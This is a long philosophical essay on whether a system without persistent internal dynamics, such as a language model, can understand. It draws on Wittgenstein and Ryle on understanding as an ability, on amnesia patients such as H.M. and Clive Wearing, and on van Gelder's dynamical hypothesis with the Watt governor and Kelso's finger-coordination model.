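# Can a system without persistent internal dynamics understand? Arguments from dynamical systems and embodied cognition

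## The question and the terms it depends on

The question is whether a system without persistent internal dynamics can understand. A pocket calculator returns 56 for 7 × 8 whatever sums came before. A rat's response to the smell of food depends on its internal state. A hungry rat goes looking, while one that has just eaten may not stir, and this state keeps changing whether or not there is food around. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think this kind of difference determines what can understand. On their view, a mind is a process that keeps itself going through time, and a system that only turns inputs into outputs understands nothing, however good the outputs are.

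The view is older than language models (programs such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues), but they are now an obvious target for it. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, report a survey that asked researchers in natural-language processing whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of the 480 who replied, 51% thought so and 49% did not. The respondents work on these systems, so ignorance of them probably doesn't explain the split. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces such debates mainly to different assumptions about what understanding requires, and only secondarily to disagreement over evidence. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, add that authors in different disciplines use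 the word "understanding" in different senses. Persistence through time is one proposed requirement, but "persistent internal dynamics" can itself mean at least five things.

### State, and systems without it

The state of a system is the set of values of its variables at a time which, together with later inputs, fix what the system does next (or fix the probabilities, if chance enters). Some systems can do without one. They compute a fixed function,

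y = f(x),

so that the same input x always gives the same output y. Such a system is stateless: its output depends only on its present input, and it keeps nothing from earlier inputs. A system with a state follows a different rule,

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ),

in which the state at step t depends on the state one step earlier and on the new input. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, use this formula to describe the mind as a process whose state evolves while outside stimuli push it about.

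Suppose a device receives a string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and after each digit reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. It needs to store only one value, which flips whenever a 1 arrives. On the string 1, 0, 1 it reports odd, odd, even. If another 1 arrives, it reports odd. The last two digits are both 1 but the reports differ, so the device can't determine its report from the latest digit alone.

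A stateless device can still do the task if it gets the whole string at once. In the network Mozer and colleagues describe, the first layer works out odd or even for each pair of digits, the next layer combines pairs into groups of four, and so on, so a string of n digits takes log₂ n layers (three for eight digits). Whether a task calls for a state therefore depends partly on what counts as one input. Similarly, the calculator has to hold the 7 while the user reaches for the 8, so it is stateless only if the whole sum counts as the input. This matters a good deal for language models because the text so far goes back in as input at every step.

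In a feedforward network, activity passes once from input to output, without returning to an earlier stage. In a recurrent network, activity feeds back, so the network's present state depends on its earlier state. People often use "feedforward" and "stateless" interchangeably, but "stateless" also has a looser use. Lin (2026) notes in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that "stateless", applied to a language model's stored knowledge, means only that the model's weights (the numerical connection strengths set by training) stay fixed while the model is in use. A model that is stateless in this sense can still have access to a whole conversation.

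### Five meanings of persistence

An animal has all of the following at once, which is probably why they are so easy to run together.

1. State carried between steps of a task. A tally counter, the kind a doorman clicks as people come in, holds its total from one click to the next. Between clicks nothing in it moves.

2. Feedback inside the system, where activity returns to an earlier stage and goes through it again. Looped transformers, a variant of the usual language-model design, send activity through the same layers several times before producing an answer. Mozer and colleagues point out that this does not let the model carry a state forward indefinitely. The model handles all positions in the text in parallel, so each updated state has to sit in a higher layer than the last, and sooner or later the layers run out. The converse case is simpler. A thermometer display that averages the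 last five readings keeps them in a row, moves each one along and drops the oldest. It carries a state and contains no loop.

3. Activity that continues without input. A wound clock ticks on in an empty room, but no amount of ticking teaches it anything.

4. Lasting change from experience. Take a spam filter that its owner retrains every night on the day's mail. During the day it treats each message as if there were no others, yet on Tuesday it may block a message that it let through on Monday. A language model in ordinary use is the reverse case. As Lin describes it, the weights are frozen, so the model learns nothing lasting from a conversation, while the conversation itself stays available as long as it fits in the context window (the stretch of text the model can take in at once).

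5. Self-maintenance, where the activity of the system keeps up the conditions for that same activity. A candle flame melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, so it has a little of this, and it remembers nothing. A robot might carry a state, contain feedback loops, stay active in the dark and learn from its mistakes, and still rely on other people to build it, charge it and replace its parts.

The word "dynamics" doesn't help to choose among these meanings, because in the broad sense a dynamical system is any set of interdependent variables that change over time by a rule that depends on their current values. Even a tally counter could qualify, though some writers use the term more narrowly. The meanings also don't form a scale on which each includes those before it. The flame fits the fifth meaning but not the fourth, and the reverse is true of the spam filter.

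### A working account of understanding

Philosophers have mostly studied understanding by asking what someone who understands can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics who can make sense of an engine they have never seen and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. Alison Hills calls the ability behind this "cognitive control". Someone may believe, because a friend said so, that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but have hardly any idea how the two claims are connected. That person lacks the ability to use the connection, for example to draw further conclusions from it. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, finds considerable agreement that the abilities include constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions, although she denies that they amount to a special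 kind of practical know-how.

This report's working account is that a system understands something to the extent that it can use it, explain it, draw inferences from it and apply it to new cases. "Comprehend" means the same here. Whether this ability is also a process that takes time is a separate question.

An example from Mitchell and Krakauer shows why the demand for new cases matters. BERT, an early language model, scored close to human level on a test that required it to choose which of two statements fitted an argument. Other researchers then noticed that the presence of words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer, and they altered the test to remove this clue. BERT's score fell to about chance, so its original score was poor evidence that it followed arguments.

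Understanding language often involves inferences that go beyond the words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone who praises a colleague only for always being on time. A listener who understands the remark infers that the speaker could think of nothing better to say. *What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shallow understanding, which works out how the words of a sentence fit together, from deep understanding, which builds a mental model of the situation and connects it with the rest of what one knows. The paper cites the finding that the brain's language areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog, and concludes that the deeper processing happens elsewhere in the brain. On this view, understanding has different depths, and anyone who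 denies that a machine understands ought to specify which depth they mean.

Philosophers also dispute whether it matters how someone came to grasp a subject. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader of a history book full of errors whose dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth, and holds that the reader could still understand the history. Critics such as Pritchard reply that the grasp has to come from a reliable source or method. If the critics are right, a system's past affects whether it understands, but it doesn't follow that anything in the system must persist or keep changing now.

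### Understanding and consciousness

A being is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if there is something it is like to be that being: it has experiences. Understanding in the working sense is a different property, and the two can at least appear to come apart in people. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for the real thing. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, and turn out to be well wide of the mark. The feeling was there and the understanding wasn't. (Neither result shows that a being with no experience at all could understand. A feeling of insight is only one kind of experience.)

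Many participants in this debate disagree about whether understanding requires subjective experience. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) describes a chatbot called Z, which excels on every possible benchmark but seemingly has no subjective experience. The paper argues that different schools in AI would disagree about whether Z understands because they define the word differently. In *Understanding without Consciousness*, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) defend a version of the view that a system like Z could understand, by distinguishing the structure of meaning from the experience of having access to it.

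Distinguishing understanding from consciousness matters because the best-known arguments that appeal to feedback and to life are about consciousness. Millière and Buckner report two objections to the idea that language models are conscious. One is that the standard transformer, the network design behind most of these models, lacks the recurrent processing that leading theories of consciousness require. The other is that consciousness depends on the fine-grained workings of living, metabolising bodies. Either objection may be sound, but it counts against understanding in the working sense only if understanding requires experience, and that claim needs its own argument.

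### Three kinds of claim, and the bare argument

"Understanding requires persistent dynamics" could be a constitutive claim about what understanding consists in, a causal claim about what produces it, or an evidential claim about how to detect it. A melody consists in notes that follow one another, so a single instant contains no melody. Lessons caused the pianist to be able to play, but playing does not consist in having had lessons. Wrong notes are evidence that the pianist doesn't know the piece, though a broken piano would produce them too.

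Following a story shows how this distinction applies to state carried between steps. The constitutive claim would be that following a story partly consists in keeping a picture of events and revising it as the story goes on. The causal claim is that people can follow stories because they hold earlier sentences in memory. This claim is weaker and much easier to believe, and it leaves room for a system that follows stories by other means. Mozer and colleagues explain the success of transformers roughly this way, arguing that a transformer has access to its entire input and so can often find the right passage instead of tracking a changing situation.

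The evidential claim would be that a system that carries no state is likely to become inconsistent over an exchange. As an example, Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 (Fast), a Google model since superseded, to think of a number between 1 and 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It indicated that the number was lower than 60, then lower than 41, then higher than 70, which is impossible. But they also observe that a model could play the game without having any number in mind, by choosing replies that agree with its earlier ones, so faultless play would not show that a hidden number persisted. One inconsistent game also doesn't show that the model understood nothing about numbers. Millière and Buckner state the general rule that performance is at best defeasible evidence of competence, and that a failure may come from something unrelated to the ability being tested.

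The argument that all this bears on is short.

1. Understanding requires persistent internal dynamics.
2. This system has no persistent internal dynamics.
3. Therefore this system does not understand.

The argument is valid if "persistent internal dynamics" means the same in both premises and "requires" means a strict requirement. If the first premise is only about how humans come to understand, it does not rule out a machine coming to understand in another way. If the premise is that a lack of such dynamics is evidence against understanding, the conclusion is at most probable, and good enough performance on new cases could outweigh that evidence. If the premise is the stronger causal claim that nothing could acquire the abilities involved in understanding without the dynamics, a single system that had the abilities but lacked the dynamics would refute it. Only on the constitutive version,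 in which the dynamics are part of what understanding is, would a system without them fail to understand no matter what it did. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether talk of understanding in language models is a category error, and only the constitutive version would make it one.

Lin has published a similar argument. He holds that current models show substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, meaning that they use information appropriately across tasks. But they lack embodiment, "persistent online learning" and a stable internal state of the kind that would support "human-like, experiential understanding". This is more careful than the bare argument because it denies models only one kind of understanding. It also shows that "persistent" can refer to different things. Online learning is lasting change from experience, while a stable internal state sounds more like state carried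 along. The word "experiential" also reintroduces consciousness.

Whether the second premise is true depends on what "persistent internal dynamics" means. If it means carried state, even a tally counter has it, so the premise is false of the counter. If it means self-maintenance, an ordinary desktop computer lacks it, so the premise is true of the computer, and the argument depends entirely on the claim that nothing can understand unless it maintains itself. An argument that bases its first premise on animal metabolism and its second on a feedforward wiring diagram uses the phrase in two different senses.

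## Is understanding an ability or a process that takes time?

People talk about understanding sometimes as an event and sometimes as an ability. A student suddenly understands a proof, and the same student has understood English since childhood. If understanding is an ability, a person can have it without using it, and then it is hard to see why anything has to be going on when they aren't using it. The best-known case for the view that understanding is an ability comes from the twentieth-century philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle.

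### Wittgenstein on understanding in a flash

Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, connects the meaning of a word with its use. He then considers the objection that use extends over time, whereas we grasp the meaning of a word all at once. A mental picture, one natural candidate for what we grasp, doesn't determine how we use the word. Someone who pictures a cube on hearing "cube" could still apply the word to a triangular prism, given a suitable way of projecting one shape on to the other. Adding a second picture with the lines of projection drawn in doesn't help, because people could apply that picture in different ways too. Wittgenstein thinks that if the same thing came to mind on two occasions but the person went on to use the word differently, we would deny that it had the same meaning both times.

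In his other main example, one person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and a second person, watching, exclaims "Now I can go on!" The watcher may have tried out formulas and found that n² + n − 1 fits, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, recognised the series, or simply written down 41 with a feeling that it was easy. None of these is necessary for understanding. None is sufficient either, since the formula, for example, could occur to a person who had no idea what to do with it.

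Wittgenstein doubts that understanding is a further process hidden behind all of these. Even if we found something that happened in every case, he asks, why should that be the understanding? In his view, the watcher is right to say "Now I can go on" because of the circumstances in which the formula came to mind, such as having learned algebra. "Try not to think of understanding as a 'mental process' at all", he advises. He does accept that there are mental processes, such as hearing a sentence.

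This is a strong argument against identifying understanding with any particular conscious episode. It is a weaker argument against identifying it with an unconscious mechanism shared by everyone who can continue the series. Someone could reasonably look for such a mechanism, but they would first have to find out who can continue the series, so the ability would still be the test of whether they had found the right one.

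Wittgenstein returned to the subject in *Zettel*, a collection of remarks published after his death, where he denies that intention has "genuine duration" and observes that nobody could time knowledge, ability or understanding with a stopwatch, as one might time an impression. Mole (2018), in *Wittgenstein on the duration and timing of mental phenomena*, argues that Wittgenstein isn't claiming that understanding has no duration at all, which would be implausible. Someone might understand the scoring of one-day cricket from the day she studied the rules until the day the authorities changed them. Her understanding has a beginning and an end, but it doesn't flare up and die down in between as a pain might. Wittgenstein draws this contrast in the *Investigations*, where he points out that it is ordinary to ask "When did your pains get less?" but very odd to ask "When did you stop understanding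 that word?"

### Ryle and the sleeping speaker

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle treats understanding as part of knowing how to do things. Two people watching a game of chess see the same moves, but if only one of them knows how to play, only that person can tell a clever move from a stupid one. According to Ryle, this spectator uses some competence at chess to follow the game, much as the players use theirs to play it, and doesn't infer hidden events in the players' minds.

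A person can exercise an ability of this kind in many ways. In Ryle's example, someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch knot can also imagine tying it, teach it, spot another person's mistake and work out from a bad knot what went wrong. Such abilities also come in degrees. An ordinary chess player, for example, can follow some of a champion's tactics but not all.

Ryle calls such abilities dispositions. To call sugar soluble is to say that it would dissolve if put in water, so it is soluble even while dry. Likewise, when we say that John Doe knows French, we mean that he can be expected to cope with most ordinary French when he meets it, not that he is doing anything at the moment. We don't withdraw the statement if he fails to respond to French while asleep, drunk or in a panic.

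Wittgenstein similarly remarked that neither a break in consciousness nor a lapse of attention interrupts a disposition, as Morelli (2018) reports in *Wittgenstein on dispositions as abilities*. In *Zettel*, Wittgenstein adds that an interruption in believing something would be a period of not believing it, and that sleep is not such a period.

Current work in epistemology also implies that a sleeping speaker can still understand a language, because people can have an ability when they aren't using it. Someone who has what Hills calls "cognitive control" over the reasons for giving to charity still has it while playing tennis. Sullivan doubts that such abilities are a special kind of know-how, so she would not accept Ryle's whole account. But she disagrees with him about what sort of ability understanding involves, which doesn't affect the point about the sleeping speaker.

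Philosophers distinguish the ability to understand (dispositional understanding) from the process of understanding something at a given time (occurrent understanding). An English speaker still understands English dispositionally while she is asleep, so having understanding doesn't require a current process of understanding. When she wakes up and follows the news on the radio, she also understands English occurrently.

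This shows less than it may seem to, because a sleeping brain is still very active. Someone could accept that the woman isn't using her English and still insist that she wouldn't know it if her brain's electrical activity stopped. Some operations on the aorta are a harder case for that view. Surgeons cool the patient until this happens, and patients who recover well don't have to relearn their language. It seems natural to say they knew it throughout. But the cells stay alive in both cases, so neither shows whether understanding requires a system that maintains itself.

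### What the ability rests on

Suppose two people are asleep, and only one of them understands English. Some difference between them now seems necessary to explain why only one would answer a question in English. David Armstrong, one of the critics of Ryle covered by Place (1999) in the *Handbook of Behaviorism*, raised this kind of objection. A brittle pane of glass differs in structure from a tough one before anyone hits either of them. In the same way, a disposition to use English needs a lasting basis in the person who has it.

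Ryle anticipates a version of this and rejects it. Some people ask how "John Doe knows French" could be true unless something were now going on behind the scenes. Ryle thinks they have mistaken a statement that licenses predictions for a report of an event. This is a good answer to anyone who postulates a hidden process, but it is weaker against Armstrong, because the structure of a pane of glass isn't an event either.

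Wittgenstein is more cautious. He grants that we may think of knowing the alphabet as a state of some apparatus, perhaps the brain, but says we would then need a way to find out how the apparatus is built that doesn't rely on what it does. When his opponent insists that training must set up connections in the brain, he asks whether we know this or just find that kind of explanation convincing.

There is now a good deal of evidence that people's knowledge has a basis in the brain. An American illustrator known as LSJ contracted a viral inflammation of the brain at 57. *Profound loss of general knowledge in retrograde amnesia* reports that she lost about 96% of her hippocampal volume on the left and 100% on the right. The hippocampus is a structure deep in the brain that people need to form new memories of facts and events. The illness also damaged the front of her temporal lobes, and she lost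 much of her general knowledge. This loss would be hard to explain if the knowledge had no basis in the brain.

So Armstrong is probably right, at least about people, that understanding involves something that persists. But what persists may be a structure, which needs little or no dynamics. This raises the question of whether something as inert as a printed table could be the basis of understanding.

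Wittgenstein describes a shopkeeper who receives a slip of paper marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens the drawer marked "apples", looks up "red" in a table to find a colour sample, and takes out one apple of that colour for each number up to five. The table lasts from one customer to the next, but on its own it is like Wittgenstein's brake lever, which isn't even a lever when separated from the rest of the mechanism. In *Zettel* he imagines having a sentence in cipher, together with the key. He has everything he needs to understand the sentence, yet he would say that he didn't understand it until he had deciphered it.

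A table can therefore be part of the basis of an ability, if something else can read it and act on it. Whether the table and its reader together understand depends on how much they can do. The colour table lets the shopkeeper match apples to a colour word. It doesn't help anyone explain a mistake about colours, so it supports few of the varied things Ryle expects someone who understands to be able to do.

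A language model's fixed weights do nothing until a computer runs them. Whether the running model understands depends on how wide a range of new cases the weights enable it to handle, which has to be judged from the evidence for each model. Unchanging weights don't by themselves rule out understanding, since a sleeping speaker's grasp of English doesn't have to change overnight either.

A second reply to the dispositional account is that exercising an ability takes time. Mole discusses a puzzle from *Zettel* in which a person can do a 90-second calculation only while their pulse stays above a certain rate. Suppose their pulse will drop below that rate at noon. Can they do the calculation at one minute to noon? If they had started a minute earlier, they would now be in the middle of it and would finish in time. If they start now, they won't finish. So a person can do something that takes 90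 seconds only if the right conditions last for 90 seconds.

It follows that a system in which no process could ever take place could not use anything stored in it. But requiring that some process be possible is a very weak requirement. A feedforward network meets it because activity takes time to pass through the network, and a pocket calculator meets it because multiplying takes time. Neither needs any activity to continue after it produces the answer.

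### People who cannot form lasting memories

Perhaps understanding requires persistence in the fourth sense, meaning that experience keeps changing the system. People with profound amnesia are the obvious test, because they form no lasting memory of most of what happens to them.

The most famous patient is Henry Molaison, known in the medical literature as H.M. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could form hardly any new memories of facts or events, but he kept his intelligence and language and could still hold a conversation. Brenda Milner, a psychologist who studied him for decades, described how he once kept the number 584 in mind for about fifteen minutes. He added the digits to get 17, subtracted 8 to get 9, and split the 9 into 5 and 4. Shortly after his attention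 moved on, he had forgotten both the number and the method. He plainly understood the task and the arithmetic for as long as he could keep them in mind.

Clive Wearing, a British musician, lost his memory to the same kind of viral inflammation as LSJ. Servais, Gérard and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients with severe amnesia*, call his amnesia one of the most severe ever reported. He repeatedly wrote in his diary that he was now awake, each time believing he had only just become conscious. The title of a 2005 documentary calls him the man with the seven-second memory, but that isn't a measurement of his memory span. His diary entries are short, grammatical sentences that express what he believed, so he must have been able to hold a thought long enough to write it down.

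Servais and colleagues describe three more patients with this feeling of having just woken up. All three had autoimmune inflammation of the hippocampus on both sides. One, a man of 50, couldn't give his address or his sons' ages, and the examiners stopped a word-memory test after he struggled badly with the first two attempts at recall, but his language was normal. Another, aged 45, forgot things within a few seconds to a few minutes and got none of the five questions about the date right, but he had no trouble naming objects. He told his doctors, "I have the impression that I just woke up from a three-minute nap". To make that comparison, he had to understand what naps are, roughly how long they last and what was strange about his situation.

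Servais and colleagues examine how amnesia affects the experience of time, but their cases also bear on understanding. They mention another patient, K.C., who had profound amnesia and couldn't imagine events in his own future, but could still reason about the long-term consequences of his decisions. Drawing such inferences is a central part of understanding in the working sense, and K.C. could do it even though he wouldn't remember doing it.

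Amnesia is not a clean case of a mind that experience never alters, because these people still change in some lasting ways. Molaison got better from day to day at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage* reports that LSJ, a skilled amateur viola player before her illness, could still learn new music. The experimenters tested her on the day she practised and again 14 days later. But it is difficult to see how getting better at mirror drawing could have enabled Molaison to understand a question about his breakfast.

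A better objection is that all these patients learned their language before they fell ill, so experience had already changed them, even if it has now mostly stopped doing so. The cases therefore leave open whether understanding has to come from past learning, but they count against the stronger claim that a system must keep forming lasting memories to understand what it encounters now. Amnesia does limit what people can understand. Someone who forgets the first chapter of a novel before reaching the second won't follow the story, and can't master a new subject that takes months to learn.

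The cases don't count against every other kind of persistence either. The man who forgot within minutes still had to keep a question in mind while he answered it, so he carried a state over a short span. He also maintained himself as any living body does, with a beating heart and cells that repaired themselves. An enactivist, who thinks that understanding depends on self-maintenance, can therefore accept everything the clinicians report.

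### Following a sentence or a proof

The short span matters because a sentence takes time to hear. Wittgenstein, in an earlier text that Mole quotes, asks whether we understand a sentence once we have uttered all of it or while we are uttering it. The question is awkward because it combines an ability with a process. Once a listener has taken in a sentence, understanding it is again an ability, for instance to answer questions about it. Following the sentence as it arrives is a process, in which earlier words must affect how the listener handles later ones.

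A listener who hears "The key that the guards carry opens the gate" one word at a time, with no chance to go back, must match "carry" with "guards" and "opens" with "key", which came five words earlier. To check the grammar alone, the listener must remember whether each noun that doesn't yet have its verb is singular or plural. Two such nouns allow four combinations, and k nouns allow 2ᵏ, so the listener needs at least k bits of memory (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question).

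The reasoning applies to any system that receives its input in steps. If two beginnings leave the system in the same state, it will treat any given continuation the same way after either one. So if N beginnings each call for different treatment later, the system needs at least N states, or log₂ N bits. Tracking grammar takes few states, because people seldom have more than two or three nouns still without their verbs. Following what the sentence is about takes more, since the listener may need to know which key it was and why the guards had it. How much more depends on what later sentences require.

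The standard proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction makes the dependence easier to see.

1. Suppose that √2 = p/q, where p and q are whole numbers with no common factor.
2. Then p² = 2q².
3. So p is even, and we can write it as 2r.
4. Substituting gives 4r² = 2q², so q² = 2r², and q is even too.
5. But then p and q have the common factor 2, which contradicts the first line.

Readers of the proof that √2 is irrational who have forgotten the first line by the time they reach the last can agree that p and q are both even and still see no contradiction. They may have accepted each step, but they haven't followed the proof. After line 3, a reader needs lines 1, 2 and 3 to follow the rest. After line 4, the reader no longer needs line 2, only lines 1, 3 and 4. The reader never needs more than three earlier results at once and can forget them all when the proof is over, though someone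 who did so would no longer understand why √2 isn't a fraction.

Readers who have the proof on paper can look back instead of remembering, but they still have to connect the first line to the last. Like the layered odd-or-even network, a system that receives the whole proof as a single input doesn't need to carry a state from one input to the next. But it does need to make the result of one step available to the step that uses it. For example, to follow this proof step by step, the system must work out that p is even before it can substitute 2r for p in line 4.

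## The hypothesis that cognitive agents are dynamical systems

Someone checking the proof about √2 works in steps, each using the result of an earlier one. From the 1950s on, many cognitive scientists assumed that thinking in general works this way, much as a computer program does. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder suggested that it might work more like a device for controlling steam engines. He developed the idea in a 1998 paper, published with commentaries by other researchers and his replies.

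Van Gelder describes cognition as ongoing change, with no set time at which an input arrives or the job is done. His work is therefore a natural place to look for an argument that stateless systems can't understand.

### The Watt governor

A steam engine speeds up when its load drops or its fire burns hotter. James Watt's governor, from the late eighteenth century, corrects for this. The engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle, which carries two hinged arms, each with a weight at its end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the throttle valve. Less steam gets through, so the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

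Van Gelder compares this with an imaginary governor that does the same job by calculation:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If the two match, go back to step 1.
4. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it needs to change, and calculate how far to turn the valve.
5. Turn the valve and go back to step 1.

This device needs something inside it that stands for the engine's speed, such as a number in a register. It also works in a repeating sequence, and has separate parts for measuring, calculating and turning the valve. Van Gelder thinks a device with any one of these features "will standardly possess the others" (quoted in Eliasmith, 1997, *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*). In his view Watt's governor has none of them. The arms, the valve and the engine all change at the same time, and each affects the others.

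Van Gelder gives this equation for the arms:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, and n is the gearing, so that nω is the speed of the spindle. l is the length of the arms, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and r depends on the friction at the hinges. The left-hand side is the acceleration of the angle. On the right, the first term is the outward effect of the spinning, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is friction, which opposes the arms' movement.

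When the arms have settled, the angle has no velocity and no acceleration. The left-hand side and the friction term are then both zero, which leaves

(nω)² cos θ sin θ = (g/l) sin θ.

If the arms aren't hanging straight down, sin θ isn't zero and we can divide by it:

cos θ = g / (l n²ω²).

Suppose the arms are half a metre long. At a spindle speed of 5 radians per second (about 48 turns a minute), cos θ = 9.81 / (0.5 × 25) = 0.785, so the arms settle at about 38 degrees. At 6 radians per second, cos θ = 9.81 / (0.5 × 36) = 0.545, and they settle at about 57 degrees. Below roughly 4.4 radians per second, the formula gives a cosine greater than 1, which is impossible, and the arms hang straight down.

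The equation also describes how the arms move from one equilibrium angle to another. If the spindle suddenly speeds up from 5 to 6 radians per second, the arms are still at 38 degrees, but the outward effect of the rotation is now greater than the pull of gravity. The arms accelerate outwards, at first by about 5.35 radians per second squared, and with little friction they overshoot the new equilibrium angle of 57 degrees and swing back before they settle. Predicting their position a moment later requires their present angle, their velocity and the speed of the spindle. The angle and its velocity are therefore part of the governor's state.

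The engine's speed appears in the equation as a fixed number, but the arms also affect that speed through the valve. Van Gelder calls this mutual dependence coupling.

Watt's governor has carried state and feedback, the first two of the five kinds of persistence distinguished earlier. It stops when the steam runs out, doesn't learn, and needs someone to maintain it. But the calculating governor also has carried state and feedback. It must store the measured speed at least until it has made the comparison, and its adjustments change the next measurement. So the important difference between the two machines isn't that only one has persistent dynamics.

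### What the hypothesis claims

In the 1998 paper, van Gelder bases the difference on the kinds of quantities involved. He uses "dynamical" in a narrower sense than the one given earlier, applying it only to systems that are quantitative in at least one of three ways.

A system is quantitative in state if there are distances between its states and its behaviour depends on those distances. Governor arms at 38 degrees behave much like arms at 39 degrees and rather differently from arms at 57. A cash machine is not quantitative in this way, because if the right code is 4822, it rejects 4821 just as it rejects 9107.

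A system can also be quantitative in time, which means that how much it changes depends on how much time has passed. Such a system has a rate of change. A chess program will choose the same moves on a computer half as fast (unless it is playing against the clock), but a juggler who moves at half speed will drop the balls.

Finally, how a system changes may depend on how fast it is already changing. The governor's changes do, because friction slows its arms only while they are moving.

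The dynamical hypothesis has two parts. One, the nature hypothesis, is that for every kind of cognitive performance in a natural agent, such as a person or an animal, the agent contains or takes part in some quantitative system whose behaviour is that performance. This must hold at the highest level relevant to a causal explanation of the performance. One person is many such systems at once. Their variables could be the strengths of the person's preferences rather than the firing rates of neurons, and some may lie outside the body, such as the pattern of light that reaches a walker's eyes.

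The knowledge hypothesis is that scientists can and should understand cognition in dynamical terms. This means building models from equations like the one for the governor, and studying which states are stable and how one pattern gives way to another. Van Gelder thinks succeeding at this would be the best evidence for the nature hypothesis.

The rival view is that people are digital computers. Van Gelder defines a digital computer as a system that moves between discrete states in steps, according to an algorithm, and whose states we can systematically interpret as being about something. He allows that a digital computer can simulate a dynamical system, but this doesn't make the system a computer. For example, astronomers can calculate the orbits of the planets even though the planets don't calculate anything.

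One of his main reasons for preferring the dynamical view is that cognition happens in real time, and getting the timing right is often essential. Another is that the brain, the body and the surroundings are probably all dynamical systems, so it would be easier to explain how cognition fits with them if it were dynamical too. He also cites the success of dynamical models elsewhere in science, and the need to explain how so much structure arises and lasts without anyone to build it. He admits that none of these arguments is conclusive.

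The argument from time is probably the closest to the idea that a mind must be a process, but it doesn't count decisively against computation. Nick Chater and Ulrike Hahn, two psychologists who commented on the 1998 paper, point out that researchers have built computational models to predict how long people take over a task. *Place of Time in Cognition* concludes more generally that the dynamicists' arguments against symbolic models fail. A theory of human cognition has to account for timing, but it doesn't follow that a system whose timing is different, or doesn't matter, couldn't do what people do.

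### Wagging two fingers

The hypothesis has at least one neat success, in work by Scott Kelso on how people coordinate their index fingers. At low speeds, people can comfortably wag them in two ways. In the in-phase pattern, the fingers move inwards together and then outwards together. In the antiphase pattern, both point left and then both point right. If people start in antiphase and gradually speed up, the pattern becomes unstable, and eventually they can only keep up the in-phase one. When they slow down, antiphase becomes possible again, but only at a speed somewhat below the one at which it broke down.

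Kelso, Hermann Haken and Herbert Bunz described this with a single variable, the relative phase φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 degrees when the fingers are in phase and 180 degrees when they are in antiphase. The basic equation is

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ,

where the ratio b/a gets smaller as the fingers go faster.

At both 0 and 180 degrees the right-hand side is zero, so either pattern would continue forever if nothing disturbed it. But real fingers are never perfectly regular. Suppose a small slip takes φ from 180 to 170 degrees. If a and b are both 1, as they might be at a low speed, dφ/dt is −0.17 + 0.68, or about 0.5, so φ increases and the fingers return to antiphase. If b falls to 0.1, dφ/dt is −0.17 + 0.07, or about −0.1, so φ keeps falling until it reaches 0.

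We can find the tipping point by looking at a very small deviation ε. Near 180 degrees,

dε/dt ≈ (a − 4b) ε,

so the deviation dies away only if b/a is greater than 1/4. Near 0 degrees,

dε/dt ≈ −(a + 4b) ε,

and the deviation dies away at any speed. This is why speeding up turns antiphase into in-phase and never the reverse. It also explains why slowing down doesn't immediately undo the change, since the fingers are by then in a pattern that is stable at low speeds as well. Later versions of the model add terms for random fluctuations and for a metronome that doesn't match the natural rhythm of the limbs.

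In the model, the switch happens because one of the two stable patterns stops being stable. Nothing in the model corresponds to an instruction to switch, which suggests that a sudden change in behaviour need not come from a decision somewhere in the brain.

Still, wagging one's fingers doesn't involve understanding anything. Eric Dietrich and Arthur Markman raised roughly this objection in their commentary. They accept dynamical explanations for some sensory and motor functions but think that language and reasoning need computation.

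Van Gelder's other main example, decision field theory, is closer to thought. In this theory, developed by Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, a preference is a quantity that builds up over time. Someone choosing between a small flat near work and a larger one further out might think about the commute, then the spare room, then the rent. Each consideration pushes the preference toward one flat or the other, and the person decides when it crosses a threshold. The preference at any moment depends on what the person has already considered, so the model has carried state. If the model is right, it describes the process that causes some human choices, but a machine that compared all the advantages in a single step might still make a sensible choice.

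### Is everything a dynamical system?

A common objection is that the hypothesis is trivially true. Evaporating puddles, orbiting planets and the voltages in a laptop all change according to rules that depend on their current state. If these are all dynamical systems, it is uninformative to say that people are too.

Van Gelder replies that the level of explanation matters. A computer calculating someone's taxes is dynamical at the level of its circuits, because their voltages vary continuously. But we would normally explain the total it reached by citing the program and the figures, and at that level the computer isn't quantitative in his sense. The hypothesis is that people are dynamical even at the highest level that explains what they think and do. That could turn out to be false, so the hypothesis isn't trivial.

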